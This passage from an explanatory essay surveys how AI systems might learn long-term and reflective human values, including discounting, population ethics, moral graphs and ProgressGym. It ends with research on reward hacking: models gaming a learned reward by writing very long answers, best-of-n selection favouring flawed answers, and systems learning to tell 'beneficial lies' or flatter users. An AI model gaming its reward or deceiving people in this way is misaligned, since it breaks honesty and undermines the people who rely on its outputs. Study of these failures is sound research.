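*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to combine conflicting preferences by pooling everyone's comparisons. If raters who discount the future at different rates compared long-term plans, a reward model that averaged their judgements could favour spending this year and saving next year, then favour the same thing again when next year came. The paper also examines a different rule, the random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery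 and follows their preferences, so nobody has a reason to lie about what they want. If the system held the lottery once and kept to the result, it would also be consistent over time, but only living people could enter.

### Futures without an end

Discounting has another attraction for designers, which is that it keeps totals finite. If humanity never died out and every generation had a welfare of 1, total welfare would be infinite, and it would still be infinite if every generation had a welfare of 2. With γ at 0.99 the totals are 100 and 200, which a system can compare. Anyone who rejects discounting needs another way to compare endless futures. Economists describe such a future as an endless list of welfare levels, one for each generation, and usually start with two requirements:

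- **Pareto.** If one future is better for some generation and worse for none, it is the better future.
- **Equal treatment.** If two generations swap their welfare levels, the future is exactly as good as before.

Discounting meets the first requirement but not the second. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless futures can meet both if it is also continuous, meaning that tiny changes in welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose one generation has a welfare of 1 and all the others have 0. Under equal treatment, it doesn't matter whether the lucky generation is the first or the millionth. But the later it comes, the longer the list matches one in which nobody has any welfare. If a ranking treats lists that match for long enough as almost equally good, the lucky generation's welfare must count for nothing,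 which violates Pareto. Diamond's proof needs only a weaker kind of continuity, so it excludes more rankings.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, no formula that assigns one number to each endless future can satisfy both Pareto and equal treatment. This holds even if each generation's welfare can take only two values, because such a formula would need more non-overlapping intervals than the number line can contain. A reward model outputs a single number, so no reward model can satisfy both requirements for all endless futures, however much data it learns from.

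A ranking doesn't have to use scores. A dictionary puts words in order without giving each one a number, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings of endless futures that satisfy both requirements. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians conclude that something exists without saying how to find it. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that nobody can write such a ranking down, because if one exists, then so do certain mathematical sets that nobody can define explicitly.

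An AI system can't contain a ranking that has no explicit description, because a program is an explicit rule, and so is a trained neural network, which consists of stored numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. More training examples wouldn't help, because people can compare only a finite number of futures and many rules would fit their answers. Any rule learned this way would violate one of the requirements in some cases or leave some futures unranked.

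A designer could reply that humanity won't last forever. If the system considers only the next 1,000 generations, it can add up their welfare and satisfy every requirement above. But the result may then depend on how many generations it counts. Suppose a policy gives the present generation 10 units of welfare and reduces each later generation's welfare by 0.01. The policy produces a net gain if the system counts 900 later generations and a net loss if it counts 1,100, and nobody knows which number is closer to how many there will be.

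Stern avoids a sharp cut-off by using extinction risk. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it can expect to last about 1,000 years, and expected total welfare is finite even though everyone who lives counts equally. This works only if the risk stays high enough. If it halved every century, humanity would have about an 80% chance of lasting forever, and the expected total would again be infinite.

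The risk also depends on what people and AI systems do. Halving it to 0.05% would double humanity's expected future to 2,000 years, but a system with extinction risk built into a fixed γ of 0.999 would assign no value to that gain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) treats the risk as something society can pay to reduce. It calculates that a planner acting on humanity's behalf would spend a lot to prevent AI from causing extinction, even if that were unlikely, and might choose not to build the most powerful systems if some risk remained.

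A designer could also accept that some futures can't be compared, and call one better than another only if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule is easy to state and satisfies both Pareto and equal treatment. But if the two totals keep overtaking each other, the rule gives no answer, and the system still has to act. Another option is to restrict the kinds of futures being ranked. If every future eventually settles into a repeating cycle, for example, an explicit rule can rank them all. For the futures that a real system is likely to consider, the impossibility results are less of an obstacle than the choice of δ, but they do mean that a designer can't avoid all hard choices by setting δ to zero.

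### Who will exist

So far, each future has contained the same generations with more or less welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that our choices also change who will live. Suppose a country can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up would make life better for a century or two and much worse after that. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after 200 years, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

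Parfit's non-identity problem arises when a policy affects which people will exist. Suppose a society depletes its resources instead of conserving them, and this changes who is born later. People who live after the resources run out can't say the policy made them worse off, because they would never have existed if the resources had been conserved. If their lives are still worth living, the policy seems to have harmed nobody, yet most people think it was wrong.

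The problem would also affect hindsight feedback. A developer could simulate people in 2250 and ask whether they are glad that the country used up its resources. They might sincerely say yes, because they would not exist otherwise. People simulated in a future where the country had conserved its resources would be just as glad of that choice. In the shopping experiments with hindsight simulation, the same shopper could have bought either television. In the resource case, the two sets of ratings come from different people, and neither set compares the two futures.

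Parfit suggested comparing how well off people are in each future, whoever they turn out to be. This clearly favors conservation when the number of people is the same, but when the number differs, the designer has to decide how to combine their welfare. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another to 20 billion with a welfare of 50 each. The second has the higher total, at 1,000 billion against 800 billion, but the first has the higher average.

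Both measures have consequences that most people find hard to accept. If only the total matters, then for any happy population, there is a larger and better one in which every life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the average matters, it would be bad to add happy people who were slightly less happy than everyone else, and in a world where everyone was in agony, it would be good to add people in slightly less agony. A system whose discount factor gave every generation equal weight would still have to choose between total and average, and it couldn't learn which to choose from living people's ratings of its essays or financial advice.

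### The time preferences of language models

Researchers have started to measure how language models weigh the present against the future, but nearly all of these tests involve small sums of money over a few weeks or years. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount up to five years later, repeating each question 20 times. The choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Preventing a loss of $1 billion in 100 years would be worth more than $20 million today at the lower rate and less than $25,000 at the higher one.

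Almost all the models chose consistently, and newer ones tended to be more consistent. In a follow-up test with six models, adding different names for the user barely changed the answers, while differences between models explained 98% of the variation. Most models could also follow a discount rate almost perfectly if the prompt specified one, so they would be good at carrying out someone else's decision about discounting. But a user who didn't specify a rate would get the model's own.

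In other tests, the models looked more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini answered a standard questionnaire with discount rates that would make $100 in 100 days worth about $86 today, compared with about $43 for the human comparison group. Telling two Qwen models to answer as a heroin user raised their discount rates by about 60%. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end. Four of the models valued later money more than the same amount sooner, which the researchers took as a sign of poor reasoning.

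Evidence on whether AI models discount the future consistently is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, and that such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that these models give considerable weight to the future, but hyperbolic discounting also leads to broken plans. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the choices of most models, including some that reason before answering, didn't follow any standard pattern of discounting. The tests used different amounts, delays and instructions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

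When asked to explain its choice, one model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) answered that it had no time preferences and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. This explanation is plausible because models' training data include many such experiments, though models' accounts of their own reasoning aren't always accurate. Such a model would reproduce people's impatience about their own money, which is poor evidence about what we owe to later generations.

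*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a more relevant test, in which GPT-4.1 had to choose between helping people alive today and protecting future generations. The researchers then trained it on 6,000 short stories in which one character argued for one side or the other. Details such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup linked that character to an elite or a less prestigious university. The table gives the share of answers that favoured future generations:

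| Version of GPT-4.1 | Open questions | Choices between charities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The sweatshirts were irrelevant to the arguments, but they either roughly doubled or slightly reduced GPT-4.1's support for future generations on the open questions. The second row is even more worrying for anyone measuring a model's values. When the universities had no connection to the characters' views, training on the stories hardly changed the model's answers to open questions but more than quadrupled how often it chose the future-focused charity, so a developer who used only one of these tests would have been wrong about the other.

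### Fairness over time

Some alignment researchers have proposed ways to share influence over time instead of choosing a single discount factor. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggest "temporal pluralism", in which a system could serve different people's values at different times. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food. The score for the whole sequence is the product of all these counts.

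With two friends, a 5–5 split after ten dinners and a 10–10 split after twenty would score 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If the assistant served only the first friend for ten dinners and only the second for the next ten, their totals would still end up equal, but the score would be 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0. The product therefore penalises long waits as well as unequal totals.

This wouldn't work for future generations without changes. Someone born in 2100 would have a count of zero at every earlier check, making the whole score zero whatever the system did. The designer would have to leave people out until they were born, and would still need to know what they wanted. Klassen and colleagues describe their proposal as a starting point and cite work by economists, including Zame, on how to combine the welfare of different generations.

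Pitis proposes a compromise he calls historical discounting, in which a system gradually gives less weight to the preferences of earlier decision-makers. He tests it on a version of the work and play example in which people slowly come to prefer occasional play. With a moderately long memory, the system plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, as the later decision-makers want. The first decision-maker gets 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. Present people would give up little by letting their successors change the plan, at least if they discount the future as heavily as in this example. But Pitis supplies the later preferences himself, whereas a real system would have to learn them from each generation as it arrived.

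People can also represent future generations in decisions made today. In experiments that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, small groups chose how to divide money between themselves and later groups. They picked the sustainable option about twice as often when one member was assigned to represent future generations. A language model could play the same role when an AI system plans something with long-lasting effects. It would have to guess how people's moral views will have changed by 2150 from text written long before then. If its training resembled the experiment with the university sweatshirts, how strongly it advocated for future generations might depend on incidental details in its training stories, such as which characters had gone to Yale.

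## Learning the values people would hold on reflection

Even if a language model correctly predicted what people in 2150 will value, those people could be wrong. The student could also be wrong a year from now. They may regret the essay because they have thought harder about it, or because a new teacher has made them feel inadequate. To learn the values people would hold on reflection, a system would have to work out what they would value if they were better informed and had thought more carefully, even though most of them have not reached that point.

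### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. They attribute four claims to the preference-based approach, and say that most alignment methods assume at least two of them:

- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and a number for each outcome can represent what they prefer.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. AI systems should do the same.
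- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

Their paper covers a lot of ground, and they describe its arguments as brief rather than decisive.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the claim about human behaviour partly because a preference is only a ranking. If the student prefers the finished essay to the coaching, the ranking doesn't show whether they are tired, think the assignment is pointless or want to visit their grandfather. An assistant needs to know the reason to predict what the student would want next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, of which a comparison between two answers records only the last. The person evaluates the options by separate values, such as learning and rest, weighs those values against each other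 as far as they can, and then decides.

Sometimes the person can't finish weighing the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country and risk poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option. Scoring each option with a single number could represent this only as a tie. An extra $100 for moving should then settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

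Defenders of expected utility reply that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose the person has no preference between staying and moving. They trade moving for staying, and later trade staying for moving with $100 less. They have lost $100 through two trades they had no reason to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work in decision theory, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. The person has already turned down moving with the extra $100, so they refuse the second trade. Gaps in someone's preferences therefore don't prove that they are irrational, and an AI system that filled those gaps could push them towards one country before they had made up their mind.

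Expected utility theory also does not specify which preferences are worth having. Someone who wanted every student to stay ignorant could satisfy all of its axioms.

The claim about serving one person has a more practical problem, which is that people's preferences depend on context, change over time, and adapt to what is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the contractors who rate answers for RLHF mostly judge how well an answer follows an instruction, or how truthful it is, rather than report their own preferences. A reward model trained on such judgements can be a good guide within that task, but it contains little information about what would be good for someone's life as a whole.

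The usual argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system follow expected utility theory, that the people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

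Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assign an equal chance to being each one. The theorem doesn't apply to people whose preferences leave some options unranked, because no utility function can represent such preferences. It can include future generations only if someone supplies their utility functions.

Even when people's preferences can be added up, the result depends on what they were asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is reasonable evidence that they would enjoy it but poor evidence that the model should generate those stories. The same users might support a veto for copyright holders if they had thought about the downsides.

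### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit an AI system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It also recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people.

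The people affected would negotiate these standards. Negotiation has some advantages over adding up preferences, because people who will never agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree on a few rules, and no company has to be unusually generous to follow them. If people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow a system to follow the rules they would agree to.

That last step, working out what people would agree to under fair conditions, is much like working out what they would value after careful thought. It is also the only version of the proposal that could include people who are not yet born. An assistant that knew the student valued learning would have a reason to suggest coaching. Under the standards, values can take priority over requests, but that doesn't settle whether they do in the student's case, at eleven o'clock on the night before a deadline.

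### How much informed preferences can absorb

A defender of preferences could accept most of these objections and propose using better preferences. When people make mistakes, the system should learn what they would want if they were better informed. If they care about keeping promises, the system can rank whole histories rather than single moments. It can also let one person's utility depend on another's and leave some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss all of these changes and call informed preferences a partial solution.

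They also suggest that a system could estimate informed preferences by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and by giving more weight to decisions that followed longer deliberation. The student's decision at the start of term about learning to write would then count for more than their request at midnight. They hope this assumption would help rule out the opposite values, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed fit the same behaviour. But a student might deliberate for weeks and still talk themselves into a bad plan.

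Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when a person's values change, better information doesn't always settle which values to follow. Someone may practise an art to come to appreciate it, or grow used to an oppressive environment and stop wanting anything else. They may know just as much before the change as after it, so an assistant can't choose between their old and new preferences by asking which are better informed.

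Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a broader objection. Economists and philosophers have proposed ignoring choices people make under conditions such as addiction, or correcting preferences for bias. But someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice and what counts as full information, and a ranking of options can't settle either question. Edelman and colleagues conclude that both proposals rely on judgements about what is good for people, and that these judgements come from outside the theory of preferences.

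This is right, but it applies to negotiated standards too, because someone has to decide which negotiations are fair and which assistants are good. The preference theorist can no longer claim to be neutral, but still has a workable method for the many cases in which the student simply doesn't know something, such as how much of next year's course depends on writing.

### The ideal adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton's version of informed preferences uses an ideal adviser, an imaginary version of a person who is fully informed and reasons without mistakes. The test is what this adviser would want the actual person to want, not what the adviser wants for itself. A fully informed version of the student already knows how to write and doesn't need coaching, but may still want the actual student to have it.

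In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a related target for a powerful AI system, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would predict what people would want after reflection, then act on the wishes that cohere. Suppose that after reflection, 95% of people would want children in 2150 to have clean water, but people would be evenly split on whether those children should be religious. The system could then act to protect the water, but not to promote or discourage religion.

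The philosophers David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Joe Carlsmith have questioned whether idealisation can produce an answer that people should follow. One difficulty is that there are many ways to idealise someone. A developer could give the student every relevant fact at once, let them think for a hundred years, or have them argue with their wisest friends. The order in which the student learns the facts could also matter. A student who first learned how much their career depended on writing might see the visit to their grandfather as an excuse, while one who first learned how little time their grandfather had left might never care about the career again. If both versions are equally well informed, it isn't clear which one's values should count as the student's own.

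One reply is that the assistant should act only on what all the reasonable idealisations have in common. If every version of the student wishes they could write a clear letter, the assistant has good evidence that the student values this ability, and it can leave the rest to the student. This approach is cautious and resembles the way Yudkowsky's proposal handles disagreement between people. But the more idealisations a developer includes, the less they will have in common, and deciding which ones are reasonable requires a value judgement. An AI system also can't always wait for agreement, because refusing to write the essay affects the student too.

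Another difficulty is that an adviser would seem to need to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly. Suppose one life is in a remote religious community and the other is in a large city. An adviser who remembers the city can't know what the community is like for someone who has never known anything else, because not knowing is part of that life. If the adviser forgets each life before trying the next, it can experience both as they are lived, but it then has no single standpoint from which to compare them. It could write down a score at the end of each life, but the two scores might be based on different standards.

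This is a strong objection to the idea that an ideal adviser could rank every possible life, but a much weaker one to modest uses of the idea. People often compare experiences they have not had, and sometimes do so fairly well by listening to others. The student doesn't have to live two complete lives to learn that most people who practise writing find it easier later. If two options depend on experiences that nobody can hold in mind together, the adviser could report that it can't rank them. That would fit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that some choices have no best option.

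The hardest question is why the adviser should have any authority. A version of the student who knew everything might be like a stranger to the actual student, and might find the student's ambitions boring or embarrassing. Asking the adviser what it wants *for the actual student* helps only if it still cares about the student. And if the adviser is right because it can see what is truly good, its authority comes from the facts about what is good, and a system might as well try to learn those facts.

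One reply is that the adviser's authority comes from the actual person. The student already thinks a choice based on a mistake is worse by their own standards, and would usually want someone to correct the mistake. On this view, the adviser deserves attention to the extent that the student would accept the steps that led from their present values to the adviser's. That is plausible when the steps are small, such as learning what the final exam will test. It gives little support to an AI system's claim about what humanity would want after a million years of thought. People could also accept different steps, which would bring back the problem of multiple idealisations.

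These objections make it unlikely that there is one complete set of idealised preferences for a system to discover, though they don't show that reflection is worthless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that nobody knows how to put principles as abstract as coherent extrapolated volition into practice. A system could simulate the student's adviser, but there is no real adviser to compare the simulation's predictions with.

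### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman have tried asking people to do some of this reflection themselves. In their method, moral graph elicitation, as Edelman and colleagues describe it, a language model interviews participants about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what participants would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it was kind, supportive or compassionate. A preference survey might instead ask whether ChatGPT should recommend an abortion, and an open question might get answers such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

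The method records these as values, which its designers define as criteria people use in choosing that "are not merely instrumental". Wanting the student to be able to express their own ideas might count, but wanting them to get a good mark so that they can earn more would not. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another. Their judgements form a graph in which each value is a point and connections lead from less wise values to wiser ones. A system can follow these connections to find values that people see as improvements on those they started with.

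The method draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Edelman and colleagues explain two ways one value might improve on another. The new value might correct an error or omission in the old one. For example, someone who values being supportive may realise they have been agreeing with everything a friend says, and come to value support that includes honest criticism. Or the new value might resolve a conflict between existing ones. Honesty and tact can conflict, but respect for the person you are talking to includes both and helps to explain when each should come first.

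According to Edelman and colleagues, the values participants gave in the study were not ideological slogans, even on abortion. This suggests that people who disagree politically may want similar things from someone who advises a frightened teenager. However, this is not an independent assessment, because Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman ran the study and are also among the later paper's main authors. Avoiding slogans is also easier than finding wisdom, since two people could both want the assistant to be compassionate and disagree completely about what a compassionate answer would be.

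The judgements of wisdom come closer than ordinary ratings to the values people would hold on reflection, because participants compare reasons for choosing instead of finished answers. But they are still stated preferences, given by people who have reflected for the length of an interview. If most participants share a prejudice, they may judge a more refined version of it to be wiser. The interviewer could also influence them. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what users want from what the model suggested and they accepted.

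### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to extend this approach to many kinds of AI systems, and to institutions such as markets and governments. They call for "thick models of value", which represent values along with some of the reasons and social practices behind them. A thin model would include only the student's ranking of coaching above a finished essay, while a thick one would also represent that they value writing because it lets them work out what they think, which is part of what they mean by being educated.

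They describe several ways to make a model thicker. It can restrict what counts as a value, as the moral graph does. It can require a connection to people's lives, for example by counting a rule as a norm only if a community accepts it. It can check whether a value remains useful from many points of view, or whether people could justify it to each other. And it can require each new value to demonstrably improve on an earlier one.

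Their discussion of slavery shows the connection with reflection most clearly. If a model contains only preferences, the abolition of slavery looks like an arbitrary change, like coming to prefer a different flavour of ice cream. Adding reasons lets the model represent the change as following from a more general belief in human dignity. A system could then distinguish a person who had reconsidered their values from one who had given in to pressure.

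Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they talk about. But just as a grammatical sentence can be a lie, a bad value could fit a thick model. A code of honour that required men to fight duels could pass several of these tests, because it had reasons behind it, a community that accepted it and a role in many lives. Asking whether the code could be justified to duellists' widows would be a better test, but a system would need to know which justifications people ought to accept. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations.

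### Nine centuries of changing values

An AI system could try to learn directly from the historical record of people changing their minds. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day judgements will reinforce present-day moral mistakes, and propose training systems to imitate how people corrected such mistakes in the past.

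They collected 38 GB of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws, newspapers and speeches. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each period. To measure a model's values, they asked it about moral dilemmas and worldviews and turned its answers into a list of 19 numbers. They counted two models' values as similar if their lists, treated as vectors, pointed in similar directions.

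The historical models serve as a sequence of teachers for another AI system, which learns from one century's judgements at a time. Qiu and colleagues set it three tasks:

- **Following.** The system should match the values of the current century.
- **Predicting.** It should come close to the values of later centuries, which it has not yet seen.
- **Co-evolving.** The system's answers also influence the simulated people, and the test measures whether their values still move towards those of later centuries.

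The simplest method trains the system on each century's judgements as they arrive. Qiu and colleagues compared this with extrapolation, which continues past trends into the future. Suppose the historical models reject an answer in one century (−1) and accept it in the next (+1). A straight line through these points reaches +3 a century later. The system treats this as a strong preference and trains on it three times. A second-order version allows for more complicated trends and forecasts two centuries ahead.

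They tried each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also tried continuing from the previous century's system and starting afresh each time. The table gives the better of these two results for the prediction task, where a perfect score is 45:

| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
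| Simple following | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Second-order extrapolation did best with RLHF, but simple following, which makes no forecast, did best with DPO and had the highest score overall. The RLHF result also depended heavily on training each system afresh. When each system continued from the previous one, second-order extrapolation scored only 18.1 and first-order extrapolation scored 5.1. Repeated training sometimes damaged a system's ability to follow instructions, and Qiu and colleagues gave a system zero for any round in which it produced no meaningful answers. Some of the differences in score may therefore reflect this damage rather than how well each method tracked moral change.

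Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They ran the experiments only with the smaller models, and they warn that the historical models have a limited ability to reflect the values of their time. In one of their examples, the thirteenth-century model was asked how God and the king are related, and it answered that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God. This sounds like a modern encyclopedia's description of medieval beliefs rather than the words of someone who holds them.

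There are several likely reasons. Llama 3 had already learned from a vast amount of modern text before it was trained on the historical material. Another language model had cleaned up the old documents and translated them into modern English. The collection is also mostly in English and leaves out most cultures. The people who could write in the thirteenth century were not typical of the population. A system that predicted these models perfectly might still have learned little about how people's values changed.

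### Is later better?

The prediction task has a more basic problem that better historical models would not solve. It gives a system a higher score the closer it comes to the values of later centuries, and Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress. They also say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. These claims are hard to reconcile, because treating closeness to later values as progress assumes that progress runs in the direction history took.

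The abolition of slavery supports that assumption, but people don't usually think abolition was right because it came later. If a country restored slavery in 2100, the system would lose points for opposing it. Trends can also reverse. In the texts that Qiu and colleagues collected, religious content peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. A system extrapolating from 1550 would have predicted more religion and one extrapolating from 1800 less, but knowing which forecast came true doesn't show which values were better.

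A more modest argument for paying attention to later values is that people learn from experience, and later generations can see the results of earlier mistakes. If values changed because people had better information or listened to those who had been ignored, the fact that the new values came later is some evidence that they are better. It is weaker evidence if the change came from propaganda or conquest. To tell these cases apart, a system would have to learn why people changed their minds. Thick models would try to record this information, which a trend line leaves out.

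Extrapolation also has trouble with new ideas. Qiu and colleagues point out that new concepts seem to have driven much moral progress, while their methods mostly strengthen or weaken judgements people already make. They suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy. That could produce new arguments, but someone would still have to judge whether an unfamiliar conclusion was an insight or a mistake.

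### Writing the standard down

Developers can also write down the values they want and train a system to follow them. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitutional approach and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, as examples. Written standards are easy to read and change, and developers can reflect before writing them. They could ask a system to attend to users' long-term interests even if users never rewarded this with high ratings.

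General instructions such as "be helpful" are hard to apply. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking for the answers to a take-home exam from a system instructed to be helpful. The system could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and each response is helpful in some sense. Adding "consider the student's long-term interests" would rule out little, since passing the exam is also a long-term interest. They argue that a system without a more structured account of values has to interpret such principles afresh in each situation, with no guarantee of consistency. People interpret general principles all the time too, but courts help them by recording precedents, and Edelman and colleagues accept that law has the kind of structure they want.

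In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a standard that leaves less room for interpretation. They argue that developers should align AI with people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they often reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require every system to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Systems that meet these requirements could adapt to different cultures and values.

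Kazeev and Phan want developers to measure these qualities without asking users whether they approve. A forecast can be scored against what happened, and a business plan by whether the business survives. This resembles training on later outcomes, and they recognise its main danger, which is that a system that optimises only for results may learn to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. They therefore make honesty a constraint that a system may not break, however good the result. An assistant could tell the student that practice usually helps, but not that the university will certainly detect an essay written by AI.

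Kazeev and Phan also disagree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about negotiation. If many of the negotiators accept bribery or prefer comforting falsehoods, a fair process could endorse both. A fixed floor of standards prevents this, but those standards need a source. Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which makes it a short list of idealised preferences. Accuracy and honesty are good candidates, because almost nobody wants to be deceived about things that matter to them. Lawfulness is more doubtful where the laws are unjust, which Kazeev and Phan treat as a separate problem.

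The floor is easier to check than a complete theory of reflective values because it covers much less. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which outcome counts as success, and that choosing between contested goals, such as higher earnings and greater autonomy in education, is a legitimate matter of values. A competent assistant will coach a student whose goal is to learn, and a developer can test whether the coaching worked. If the student's goal is instead to have an essay by tomorrow, a competent assistant will write a good one, and the floor doesn't require it to ask whether the student would still want that on reflection.

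## What happens when a system is trained hard on a learned measure of value

Whichever kind of long-term value a developer chooses, they have to train the assistant to increase a score. That score is a proxy for the value, whether it comes from users' ratings, a simulated year of practice or people's judgements about which values are wiser. A proxy can closely match the intended value on the assistant's current answers and still be a poor guide for training, because training changes those answers.

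### Goodhart's law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the usual statement of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with answer length. Suppose raters compare comments on students' drafts that run from 50 to 300 words, and prefer the longer ones because they contain more advice. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is true of nearly every comment it has seen. Training then lengthens the comments to 3,000 words, which no student will finish reading. The ratings can't correct the mistake because nobody rated a comment that long. Gao and colleagues saw models produce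 very long answers where short ones would have been better.

A reward model's mistakes can also be too rare for a test to find. Suppose one in 10,000 of an assistant's answers has a flaw that makes the reward model give it the highest score. A developer who checked 1,000 random answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no flawed ones. But if the assistant wrote 10,000 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score, it would have a 63% chance of choosing a flawed one. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a reward model's average error is low enough, a system trained on it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible by the true measure of value. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic sets of training data still allow the system to do much worse.

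Random errors alone don't make training harmful. Suppose a score is the true value of an answer plus independent noise, and that value and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. Answers that score 4 are then worth 2 on average, and answers that score 6 are worth 3. More training still helps, though the true value rises only half as much as the score. The true value falls while the score rises only if the score errs in a particular direction on unusual answers, as it does when it favours long ones.

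### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this effect, but paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. They used a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold" standard in place of people. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
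2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.
4. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

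At first both scores rose. Then the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising.

They used the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one to measure how far optimisation had moved the language model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, weighted by how often the optimised policy gives that answer. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.5 for the best of 32 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

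Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α is how fast the gold score rises at the start and β is how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| d | Gold score |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

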